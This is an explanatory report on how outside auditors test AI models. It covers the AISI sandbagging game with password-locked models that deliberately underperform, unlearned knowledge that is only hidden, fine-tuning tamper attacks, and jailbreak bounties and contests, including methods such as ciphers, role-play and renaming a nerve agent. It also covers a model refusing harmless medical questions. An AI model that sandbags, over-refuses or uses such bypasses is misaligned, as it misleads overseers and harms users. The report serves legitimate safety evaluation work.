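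Records of the new model's own use are even better evidence of how it behaves when nobody is testing it. A company can collect some from its staff before release, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, but outsiders need the company's permission to see them. Most records come only after release, too late to inform the decision to release the model, but the company can still restrict or withdraw it.

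## Do tests for hidden capabilities require fine-tuning the model?

An auditor can sometimes find a hidden capability without fine-tuning the model. If the model is only refusing, a helpful-only version will usually reveal the capability. Fine-tuning matters most when a model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) or when a developer claims to have removed a capability. In experiments on both situations, a little further training brought out abilities that most prompts had not.

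How much access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor wants to find out. Getting a model to show the most it can do, called elicitation, may take only better prompts and tools, but a model that is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, may not respond to those. If the auditor wants to know whether training removed a capability or only hid it, a single prompt that brings the capability back shows that it was hidden. If no prompt does, the auditor needs to try fine-tuning. Queries can't show how easily someone with the weights could undo the model's safeguards. To test that, the auditor has to try what an attacker would try, with a similar choice of data and training methods.

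### The UK sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose tests for them. Two of the models sandbagged on at least one test and three were benign. A blue team of the same size had the weights of all five but didn't know how the red team had made them. It had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests. For comparison, it also had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model it knew to be benign.

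The red team password-locked both sandbaggers by training them to do badly unless the prompt contained a trigger. It could then prove that the ability was still there by supplying the trigger. The red team also trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so that their mistakes looked genuine, and gave some of the models odd but harmless behaviors to cause false alarms.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and probe activations, but it couldn't train the models or use gradients. In the second, it had 80 person-hours and could also train each model on up to 16 correct demonstrations per test. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

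| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

After phase one, the blue team was right about one model in five, and it named Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. To win, the team had to assign at least a 90% chance of sandbagging to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model. Taylor and colleagues think this led it to exaggerate its confidence, but exaggerated confidence can't explain why it ranked a sandbagger as less suspicious than all three benign models. Its correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because the team gave a 92% chance that Oak was sandbagging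 on a set of reasoning tasks, where it wasn't, and 75% on the hacking exercises, where it was.

Reading transcripts had worked fairly well in a 40-hour trial game with simpler models, where it exposed one of two sandbaggers and the blue team raised no false alarms. In the final game, the blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts but found too many suspicious signs in the other models' transcripts. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts took the model's score of 49.9% as a sign that it might be aiming for a middling result. Yew was a copy of the benign comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. Those layers made it look larger, so the blue team expected it to perform better and treated its ordinary failures as suspicious.

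The team relied most on prompting. It tried many prompts on each model and looked for surprising improvements, on the theory that a model that was deliberately underperforming would have more room to improve. But some benign models improved more than Cedar did, sometimes in response to prompts unrelated to the task.

Probes for deception did better. They gave Cedar raised scores on many of the tests, more consistently than any other model. However, double negatives also triggered the probes in Baobab and Oak, and the team didn't trust them enough to change its verdict. White-box access had given the team good evidence about Cedar, but they couldn't reliably tell it from the false alarms.

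### What one correct demonstration can do

In phase two, the blue team took a transcript of a stronger model solving a task that the audited model had struggled with. The team fine-tuned the audited model on that one transcript many times, then reran the whole test. Cedar's scores rose to at least the level they reached with its password.

A single worked example can't teach a model much science. If a model scores much higher on hundreds of other science questions after it sees one example, it probably had most of the knowledge already. This reasoning fails when the example shows the model how to pass the whole test. In one test, models played noughts and crosses against an opponent that always made the same replies, so a model could win every game by copying the moves in the demonstration. Most models' scores rose to nearly 100%, whether or not they had been sandbagging.

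The blue team ran out of time before it could train Oak on the hacking exercises. The researchers later found that training Oak on one demonstration raised its score by about 35 percentage points, which they think would have exposed Oak. But Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so an auditor would have overestimated how much Oak was hiding.

Benign models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a test of graduate-level science, and the comparison model gained 10 on some reasoning tasks. Some of these gains could be luck, because the team kept whichever stage of training gave the highest score. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 50% will typically score about 5 points too high or too low by chance. The best of ten independent attempts will be about 8 points too high on average.

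If training produces a real improvement in a benign model, this matters little to an auditor who wants to know what the model can do. The first test underestimated that model too, and the test after training gives a better figure. It is harder to find out whether a model is deceptive, because benign and sandbagging models may both improve. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training to remove possible sandbagging, even when nobody can establish whether there was any.

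Training data matters a lot. Training Cedar on a science question also raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points. Oak sandbagged only on those exercises, and training it on other tasks had almost no effect on its score for them. The blue team also tried anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but neither sandbagger's performance improved, and most scores got worse. Taylor and colleagues note that this method had worked in earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game* by Hofstätter and colleagues, but that earlier work often used training data much closer to the tests.

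Training on a single demonstration might not work on a model that sandbags for reasons of its own. Such a model could perform well whenever it detected training and underperform elsewhere. Reinforcement learning could also fail, because the model could avoid producing any good answers to reward. The game had only two sandbaggers, both made from the same Llama model, so it can't show how often the method would work. For open-ended work such as research, there may also be no correct demonstration to train on.

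An auditor can try to reverse sandbagging without changing the model's weights. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that changing activations worked as well as fine-tuning on 11 password-locked models. But for those models, the method used reference activations recorded with the password present. An auditor who doesn't know the password would need another example of the model performing honestly. The method also requires access to activations, which a company may be no more willing to provide than fine-tuning access.

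### Removed or only hidden?

Some developers use unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between models that have stopped giving the unwanted answers, models in which the knowledge is weaker, and models that no longer contain it. According to the survey, most gradient-based unlearning methods produce the first kind. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues mathematically that the last stage of a model, which turns its internal state into words, can become insensitive to a fact that the earlier layers still encode. The activations then still contain information about the fact, but the outputs contain almost none.

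Prompting alone can sometimes show that a model still has knowledge it was trained to unlearn. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), researchers added irrelevant Hindi text to the questions, and a model that had supposedly unlearned the answers reached 57.3% accuracy. But an auditor whose prompts all fail can't conclude that the knowledge is gone.

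The largest comparison of prompts and tampering is *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), where tampering means changing a model's weights or activations. The researchers used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biological knowledge in Llama 3 8B. They saved several versions from each method and added one public model, for a total of 65 models. They then tried five attacks that changed the input and six that tampered with the model. The table gives the accuracy of the best version from each of five unlearning methods on a multiple-choice test of the suppressed knowledge, where guessing scores 25%.

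| Unlearning method | Before any attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An auditor who could only prompt the model would have thought that Representation Rerouting worked almost perfectly, but fine-tuning undid most of its effect. Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and on six of the eight methods a single step with 64 examples restored more than 25 percentage points.

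Tamper Attack Resistance looks like the exception, but those models had largely lost the ability to write fluently. Che and colleagues score each method by

(fall in hazardous accuracy − fall in general ability) ÷ (original hazardous accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

A perfect method would score 1. Representation Rerouting scores (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ 0.45, or 0.96, and Tamper Attack Resistance scores (0.42 − 0.38) ÷ 0.45, or 0.09. A model that has lost nearly all its knowledge is hard to attack, but it is also useless.

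The strongest fine-tuning attacks trained the models on biology papers, so the models might have relearned the material instead of recovering it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) controls for this by making a small Llama model unlearn a set of facts, fine-tuning it on 10% or 30% of them, and testing it on the rest. The model recovered much of the knowledge that wasn't in the new training data. Most of the unlearned versions recovered some knowledge even after retraining on harmless data.

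Fine-tuning can give good evidence that a capability was hidden rather than removed. If fine-tuning fails to restore the capability, the auditor may have used the wrong data or stopped too soon, but the failure is still much better evidence of removal than a set of failed prompts.

### Can tampering tests bound what prompts could bring out?

The best prompt an auditor has found sets only a lower bound on what a model can be made to do. Che and colleagues propose fine-tuning as a way to estimate an upper bound, because it lets an auditor attack the model more severely than its users could. If even fine-tuning brings out little, prompts will probably bring out little too.

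In their experiments, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. AISI then tried its own input attack, which it kept secret from the other researchers. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

This is an estimate supported by experiments, not a bound, because a particular fine-tuning run isn't guaranteed to bring out more than every possible prompt. For example, on the original Llama model, the best input attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack only 71%. The 65 models also all came from that one small model, and the test used multiple-choice questions. Answering those is very different from helping someone make a weapon.

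The estimate can also be too cautious to be much use. With Representation Rerouting, the best prompt tested reached 28% and fine-tuning reached 66%. The best possible prompt might score anywhere between those figures, or occasionally higher. If the public can only query the model, an auditor who reports 66% as the risk from customers might be badly overstating it. The method is most informative when both figures are low.

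Gentler kinds of tampering, such as removing some of the weights or fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, gave some indication of which models were more vulnerable to prompts. Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict the success of the worst input attack. Allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83, a fairly small improvement for an auditor who already has good input attacks. In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation.

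### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which allowed anyone to fine-tune the model. Tests of the original version alone would therefore have revealed little about the worst that people might do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible before releasing it. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

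They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals almost to zero and left its general abilities largely intact. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols containing deliberate mistakes for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

Before fine-tuning, the model scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused them all. Afterward, it scored above the experts, who got roughly 20%. It still did worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols. The comparison model was OpenAI's o3, in a helpful-only version for the biology tests. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. On the hardest hacking challenges, the gain was within the margin of error,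 and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the removal of refusals. A tester with a helpful-only version and a browser might therefore have found much of it with ordinary queries. But that tester couldn't have known that OpenAI's further training would add so little, a finding that was important to the decision to publish the weights.

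OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model hadn't reached "High" capability, which in biology means being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. But a failed attempt at fine-tuning, like a failed prompt, doesn't show that nobody else could succeed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were fairly small and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

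### METR's review of the method

METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release but did no fine-tuning itself. OpenAI gave METR and other reviewers a draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier trial on another model, o4-mini. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight.

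Some of METR's recommendations improved the test considerably. METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, which tests finding errors in protocols, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 hadn't beaten the experts. METR asked for further checks. An earlier version of ProtocolQA turned out to overestimate performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. At METR's request, OpenAI also provided training data closer to ProtocolQA and figures that separated refusals from lack of ability.

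OpenAI adopted only two of METR's six suggestions for more tests, however, and didn't publish clear criteria for "High" capability. It told METR that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance but didn't share them. METR could therefore examine how OpenAI had measured the model's abilities but couldn't check whether OpenAI had applied its own standard correctly.

The terms of the review also limited it. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI before publishing it. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to the confidential draft, though METR says its conclusions didn't change.

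This arrangement makes sense when a test is too expensive for outsiders to run, and OpenAI cites the resources required as a reason for using it. Reviewers can spot a bad benchmark or a missing dataset without access to the model, but they have to trust that the developer ran the training as described and made a real effort to succeed. Anyone who doubted this about gpt-oss could repeat the training after OpenAI released the weights. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of attacks and measures for such checks. If a model's weights stay private, outsiders would need the developer's help to do the same.

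*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models can give incoherent answers to safety prompts and that automated graders judge such answers unreliably. An auditor should therefore also test a fine-tuned model's general abilities, as *TamperBench* does, to avoid mistaking a broken model for a safe or a dangerous one.

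### What can replace full access to the weights?

Full access to the weights lets an auditor choose the data, the training method and the number of attempts. Each of the alternatives that require fewer resources can replace part of this access.

| Access | What it can replace | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning through an API | Training on correct demonstrations | The company may filter the data and fix the training method |
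| Helpful-only model | Training to remove refusals | The model may still sandbag, and nobody learns how hard its safeguards are to remove |
| Log-probabilities | Large numbers of repeated queries | They may not reveal an ability that training has suppressed |

Fine-tuning through an API would be enough for the method that worked best in AISI's game, provided the company accepted the auditor's data. A filter that rejects harmful training examples could make the method fail. To test for hidden ability in weapons design, the auditor would ideally train the model on a correct example of weapons design, which the filter should block. Harmless examples might reveal hidden ability in a model like Cedar but probably not in one like Oak. Charnock and colleagues therefore list "unfiltered" fine-tuning as the useful kind of access, and warn that the auditor's dataset could help criminals if it leaked.

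The training method can matter as much as the data. Standard fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce the text in the examples. An auditor without good examples needs a different loss function, such as one that rewards the model whenever its code passes a test. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on rewards of this kind. For the hacking challenges, they also tried training on successful examples, but this didn't help. An outsider limited to standard fine-tuning could not have repeated their work. A custom loss function could also penalise changes to the model's ordinary answers, to reduce the risk of making it incoherent.

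The main reason to doubt that a helpful-only model is enough is that AISI's anti-refusal training removed refusals but not sandbagging. A company's own helpful-only version might be better made, but the auditor can't assume that a model is performing at its full ability just because it no longer refuses. The auditor can check this by fine-tuning the helpful-only version, if the company allows it.

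Log-probabilities mainly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs, because the auditor can read off the chance of a rare answer instead of repeating the query until the answer appears. They help less against sandbagging, because a model that imitates a weaker one closely enough will have similar log-probabilities.

AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* says that outside testers often don't get the access that its more promising methods require. To train a model on demonstrations, an auditor could write the examples, have the company run the training, and then query the resulting model. The company wouldn't have to share its weights, but the auditor would need a way to confirm that the company had used the right examples and provided the right model.

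## What can outsiders find through public APIs and bug bounties?

Outsiders can find many failures with only an account and some money for queries. They have broken the safeguards of leading models and measured how often those models refuse harmless medical questions. They have also shown that companies hosting open-weight models often serve something different from the original. A company's terms usually limit this work before the lack of access to the weights does, because they can forbid the tests, let the company close the tester's account, or require the tester to keep the results secret.

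### Not all query access is the same

Okonkwo and colleagues used the same API as any customer, with its filters on, when they found that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly every question about rare diseases. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public contest in which people tried to get past the company's filters for chemical weapons. The entrants could also only send queries, but they had permission to attack the filters and an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was harmful enough to count. Anthropic also let two companies and the UK AI Security Institute attack prototypes of the filters. A government team that tests a model with its filters off has even more access, though it learns less about the product that customers use.

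In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple methods that were already public. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. Both are campaigning for better reporting channels, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so they have both experience of the subject and a stake in it.

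### Checking which model an API serves

Several companies sell access to Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. A company might store the weights less precisely to save money, add a hidden watermark to the text, or make a mistake in the software that picks each token. Customers would see only slightly different answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to detect this using nothing from the API but its answers. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a reference copy of the model, then counts the positions at which pairs of answers have the same token:

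score = average matches among reference answers + average matches among API answers − 2 × average matches between the two

Suppose the reference copy answers a prompt with "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the API answers with "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". The two reference answers match in two word positions, and so do the two API answers. A reference answer and an API answer match in half a position on average. The score is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3, whereas two identical models would score about zero on average.

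To judge whether 3 is high, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sources and recalculate. There are only three ways to split four answers into two pairs, so the real split would come out highest a third of the time by chance. With ten answers from each source, there are 92,378 ways, so that is much less likely.

The test caught a typical alteration 77% of the time in simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much weaker at detecting a slight loss of numerical precision. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from summer 2024, covering four Llama models, and 11 differed detectably from the weights Meta had released. If all 31 had been faithful to those weights, one or two false alarms would have been expected. Some services were further from Meta's model than a completely different model would have been. Each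 audit cost less than a dollar.

The test can't tell whether a host altered the model on purpose. It also needs a sample from the right model, which is easy to get for Llama but not for Claude or GPT-6 Astra. With a closed model, an outsider can save answers from the API and compare them with later ones. This can show that something changed, but not that the company was ever serving the model it named. An evaluator who tested a model before release could save some answers and compare them with the public product's. A new filter or system prompt might also change the answers, so the company would have to say what else it had changed.

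*DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative by Zhu and colleagues. Their method takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then uses the copy's scores to rank the API's answer among the local ones. If the two models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. This method needs fewer answers from the API, but the auditor must run the reference model locally, so it can't check a model whose weights are private.

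An unannounced change can also ruin a study of something else. Suppose a researcher reports an attack that works half the time, and the developer tries it ten times without success. Ten straight failures would happen only about one time in 1,000 if nothing had changed, so they were almost certainly testing different systems. Without a fixed version to go back to, they can't tell whether the developer fixed the flaw, updated the model for another reason, or tried the attack in a different product.

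### How a safety bug bounty works

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws that meet stated conditions. Software companies have long used them to find security holes. OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023 and had rewarded 209 submissions by March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. Safety bounties pay for reports of harmful behaviour by the model or of ways to misuse it.

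Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) both look for universal jailbreaks that produce dangerous biological information. Somebody trying to make a weapon would probably need answers to many questions, so a universal jailbreak is more worrying than a prompt that works once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a third programme, which Anthropic set up for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking.

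| Programme | Who can enter | Proof of failure | Top reward | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Accepted applicants | One technique that gets detailed answers to a secret set of questions | $35,000 | Only that the programme exists and that they took part |
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | One prompt that gets all five questions answered in a fresh chat without triggering moderation | $50,000, up from $25,000 | No prompts, answers or findings |
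| Anthropic, hacking | Anyone | A jailbreak of Fable 5 | None | The findings, once Anthropic has agreed the timing |

Anthropic gives entrants to its biology programme free access to a copy of its latest model with the current filters. It grades their reports at its sole discretion, using an internal rubric.

OpenAI (2026) also opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, which mainly covers harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways round account bans. Someone who reports that hidden text can hijack an agent has to show that the attack works at least half the time. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI sends people who find them to its private programmes.

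### What Anthropic's bounties found

Anthropic has published more results than OpenAI. Its first bounty for these filters invited people to attack a prototype protecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. The prototype had refused too many harmless requests and cost a lot to run, so Anthropic then improved the system and opened a version to the public for a week in February 2025.

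| | First bounty | Public contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | Over 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Questions to get answered | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

All 339 participants in the contest got past the first question, but only four got past the eighth, none before the sixth day. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000 and judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. The most successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the name of a nerve agent with "water".

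Anthropic points out that the contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. A criminal has no grader and would have to find out whether the instructions worked by following them. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, when it would normally have responded to people who repeatedly triggered them.

Anthropic later built filters that read the question and the answer together, after finding that attackers could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces or have the model disguise its answer. It reports that more than 1,700 hours of attacks and 198,000 attempts on the new system produced one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Some jailbreaks also cut the model's score on one science test from 74% to as low as 32%, so an attacker who gets past the filters may get poor advice.

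### When nobody wins a bounty

If many motivated people fail to break a system, that is some evidence that it is hard to break, but the strength of this evidence is easy to overestimate. Suppose each hour of attack has a 1 in 3,700 chance of producing a universal jailbreak, as the contest's single success would suggest. The chance of finding none in *h* hours is then about *e*^(−*h*/3,700). A system only as strong as the one in the contest would get through 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak 44% of the time, and through 1,700 hours 63% of the time.

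The new filters may well be stronger, and Anthropic has other evidence for that. For example, filters that read both sides of a conversation more than halved successful attacks by people. But 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak adds little to that evidence. An expert's hour of testing is also more informative than a beginner's, and most entrants need time to learn how the filters behave.

The result also applies only to what the bounty tested. A jailbreak that gets one dangerous answer doesn't count as universal, and a biology bounty doesn't test requests for help with hacking. The first bounty tested a prototype that blocked too many harmless requests to be practical, and a filter that strict will tend to block more harmful requests too.

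Some people who could have won may not have entered. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a potential entrant to OpenAI's bounty who thought that signing a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) was a lot to ask. They say that many jailbreakers publish on X instead, and cite Anthropic's warning that others might sell their methods on a black market. A forum post, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, lists strong safeguards, poor publicity and stingy grading as possible reasons why OpenAI has paid out so little. Its author thinks strong safeguards are the most likely reason, but no public record of accepted and rejected reports exists to settle the question.

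With a private bounty, the public may not know whether anyone won. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that its biology programme would become permanent and doubled the reward, but gave no results from the earlier round. Participants can't disclose them without breaking their NDAs.

### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers who test a model's refusals outside a bounty often break the company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised other people's work. Suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. Longpre and colleagues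 say that these obstacles lead researchers to delay work or choose less sensitive subjects.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that companies make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on privacy and disclosure. Researchers would have to be able to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary, so a criminal couldn't get protection just by claiming to do research. Companies would not be the only judges of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. The second is a technical safe harbour, a promise not to close researchers' accounts. Companies could let universities or non-profits vouch for researchers, or give suspended researchers a proper appeal.

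These promises can't protect anyone from prosecution. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it wouldn't charge people for good-faith security research. But HackerOne's chief legal officer says this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. OpenAI extended its existing protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, although Longpre and colleagues thought the wording was still somewhat ambiguous. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard set of promises for its customers to adopt. A company that adopts them agrees not to take legal action over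 good-faith AI research, to exempt it from some terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. These promises provide much of the proposed legal safe harbour, but adoption is voluntary, and they cover only systems the company owns or controls.

### Reporting flaws to the right people

Permission to look for flaws is of limited use if companies won't accept reports of them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies selling AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Jailbreaks were in scope 27% of the time, compared with 71% for prompt injection and 90% for model extraction (copying a model through its answers). Companies seem more willing to accept reports about threats to their own property than about harmful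 answers.

Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme because it thinks fixing them takes long-term work across several fields. It relies instead on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found they could report a single bad answer but had no way to describe a method of attack.

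Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models has to report it to each company separately. Longpre and others complained in 2025 that the reporting systems didn't fit together. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 of these systems and found that the forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and that only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version, how the reporter had accessed it and from where, but most forms had a field for only one of these details, the model's name.

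They built their own form, also called FLARE-AI, to connect the existing systems rather than replace them. It has six required fields and can send one report to several developers, incident databases and coordinating bodies, including CERT/CC, which has passed reports of software flaws between researchers and companies since 1988. Under CERT/CC's usual practice, researchers stay silent for a limited time while companies prepare a fix, then publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar body for AI that would also grade jailbreaks by a common standard. Until one exists, they want developers to publish their grading rubrics and narrow their NDAs.

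There is a good case for some secrecy, since a universal jailbreak published before the fix could help someone make a weapon. But Anthropic's NDA also covers flaws it has already fixed. Such a flaw may still work on another company's model, which is a reason to keep the exact prompt private but also to warn the other company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the NDAs don't clearly allow such warnings. Anthropic's hacking programme, which lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other affected companies, shows that a developer can manage without such an NDA. The argument for that openness doesn't seem specific to hacking.

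### Limits that better terms could remove

Most of the limits on public testing come from choices the company could change while keeping its weights private.

| Limit | Cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Account bans and legal threats | Terms of service | Safe harbour |
| Secret findings | NDAs | Time limits and exceptions for affected companies |
| High costs and low rate limits | Pricing and capacity | Research credits and higher limits |
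| No log-probabilities or raw reasoning | Choice of interface | An interface that returns them to approved researchers |
| Models that change or disappear | Choice of service | Dated versions that stay available |
| No independent check of a closed model's identity | Private weights | A reference sample from a trusted party |
| No activations or gradients | Private weights | Someone with the weights runs the computations |

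Developers have subsidised some outside testing. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists an Anthropic programme that gives safety researchers $1,000 of API credit, and sometimes more. At one cent per query, $1,000 buys 100,000 queries. If none of them produces a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.003%. If the test is a long agent task that costs $5 per run, the credit buys 200 runs, and the bound with no failures is 1.5%. The programme's standard usage policies still apply, so the credit does not give researchers permission to attempt jailbreaks.

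Companies have a commercial reason to withhold log-probabilities and reasoning, since both could help a competitor copy the model. Through its public bug bounty, OpenAI asks people to report answers that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning. Apollo Research considers access to the raw chain of thought necessary for testing deception, but a researcher who finds a way to read it has found a flaw for OpenAI to fix. OpenAI could show the same text to approved researchers under an agreement.

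Having the weights would remove nearly all of these limits, which is partly why researchers want them. Longpre and colleagues noted in 2024 that Llama was popular for red-teaming because people could run it on their own computers without risking an account suspension. Many of those researchers only sent prompts to the model. A stable API with a safe harbour might have served them equally well, and would have let them test the closed models that far more people were using.

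## Can outsiders run white-box tests without holding the weights?

Outsiders can run almost any white-box test without holding the weights, as long as someone who holds them runs the computations. Researchers already work this way with open-weight models. With a closed model, the developer has to make sure the results don't reveal the weights or the design, and the auditor has to make sure the developer has supplied the right model. In 2026, outsiders tested one of Google's closed models inside hardware meant to protect both sides, though they looked only at its answers, not its activations.

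### From structured access to research APIs

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) proposed that developers keep powerful models on their own machines and let people use them through a controlled interface. He wanted to make models useful to the public without also handing out their dangerous abilities. Bucknall and Trager applied the idea to outside researchers in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), where they asked what access researchers need and how a research API could provide it. Charnock and colleagues now use "structured access" for interfaces that let evaluators use some grey-box and white-box tools without getting the weights.

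The main designs differ in what each side sees:

| Design | What the auditor sees | What the developer sees | Main cost | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research API | Activations, gradients or the results of submitted code | Every request | Building and securing the interface | Open-weight models |
| Test written on a mock model | The mock, then the real model's results | The test code, unless the auditor can hide it | Slow rounds of approval | Optional step in the method used on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
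| Secure room | Whatever the room's computers allow | Potentially everything the auditor does | Travel, vetting and supervision | A proposal for frontier models |
| Secure enclave | The agreed results | Only what both sides agree to share | Special hardware and code review | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompts and answers only |
| Zero-knowledge proof | An answer and a proof of which model produced it | The prompt | Far slower computation | Too slow for routine use on large models |

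The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service based at Northeastern University, runs large open-weight models on its own computers and gives researchers access to them through an API. A researcher writes a short program on a laptop, such as one that records the activations at layer 40, adds a steering direction to them and lets the model finish its answer. NDIF runs the program alongside the model and sends back only the values the researcher asked to keep. The researcher doesn't need expensive hardware, and many people can share one running copy of the model.

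NDIF doesn't have to protect the weights, because anyone can download them. If the developer of a closed model accepted arbitrary programs, someone could submit one that returned the weights of layer 40. The developer could instead offer a fixed menu of operations, but auditors could then run only the tests its designers had thought of. For example, Feng and colleagues had to hold one direction constant during their intervention to separate test awareness from refusal, and a menu probably wouldn't have included that. The developer's staff could also read every program before running it. That would be more flexible, but it would take up their time and show them the tests.

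### Mock models and secure rooms

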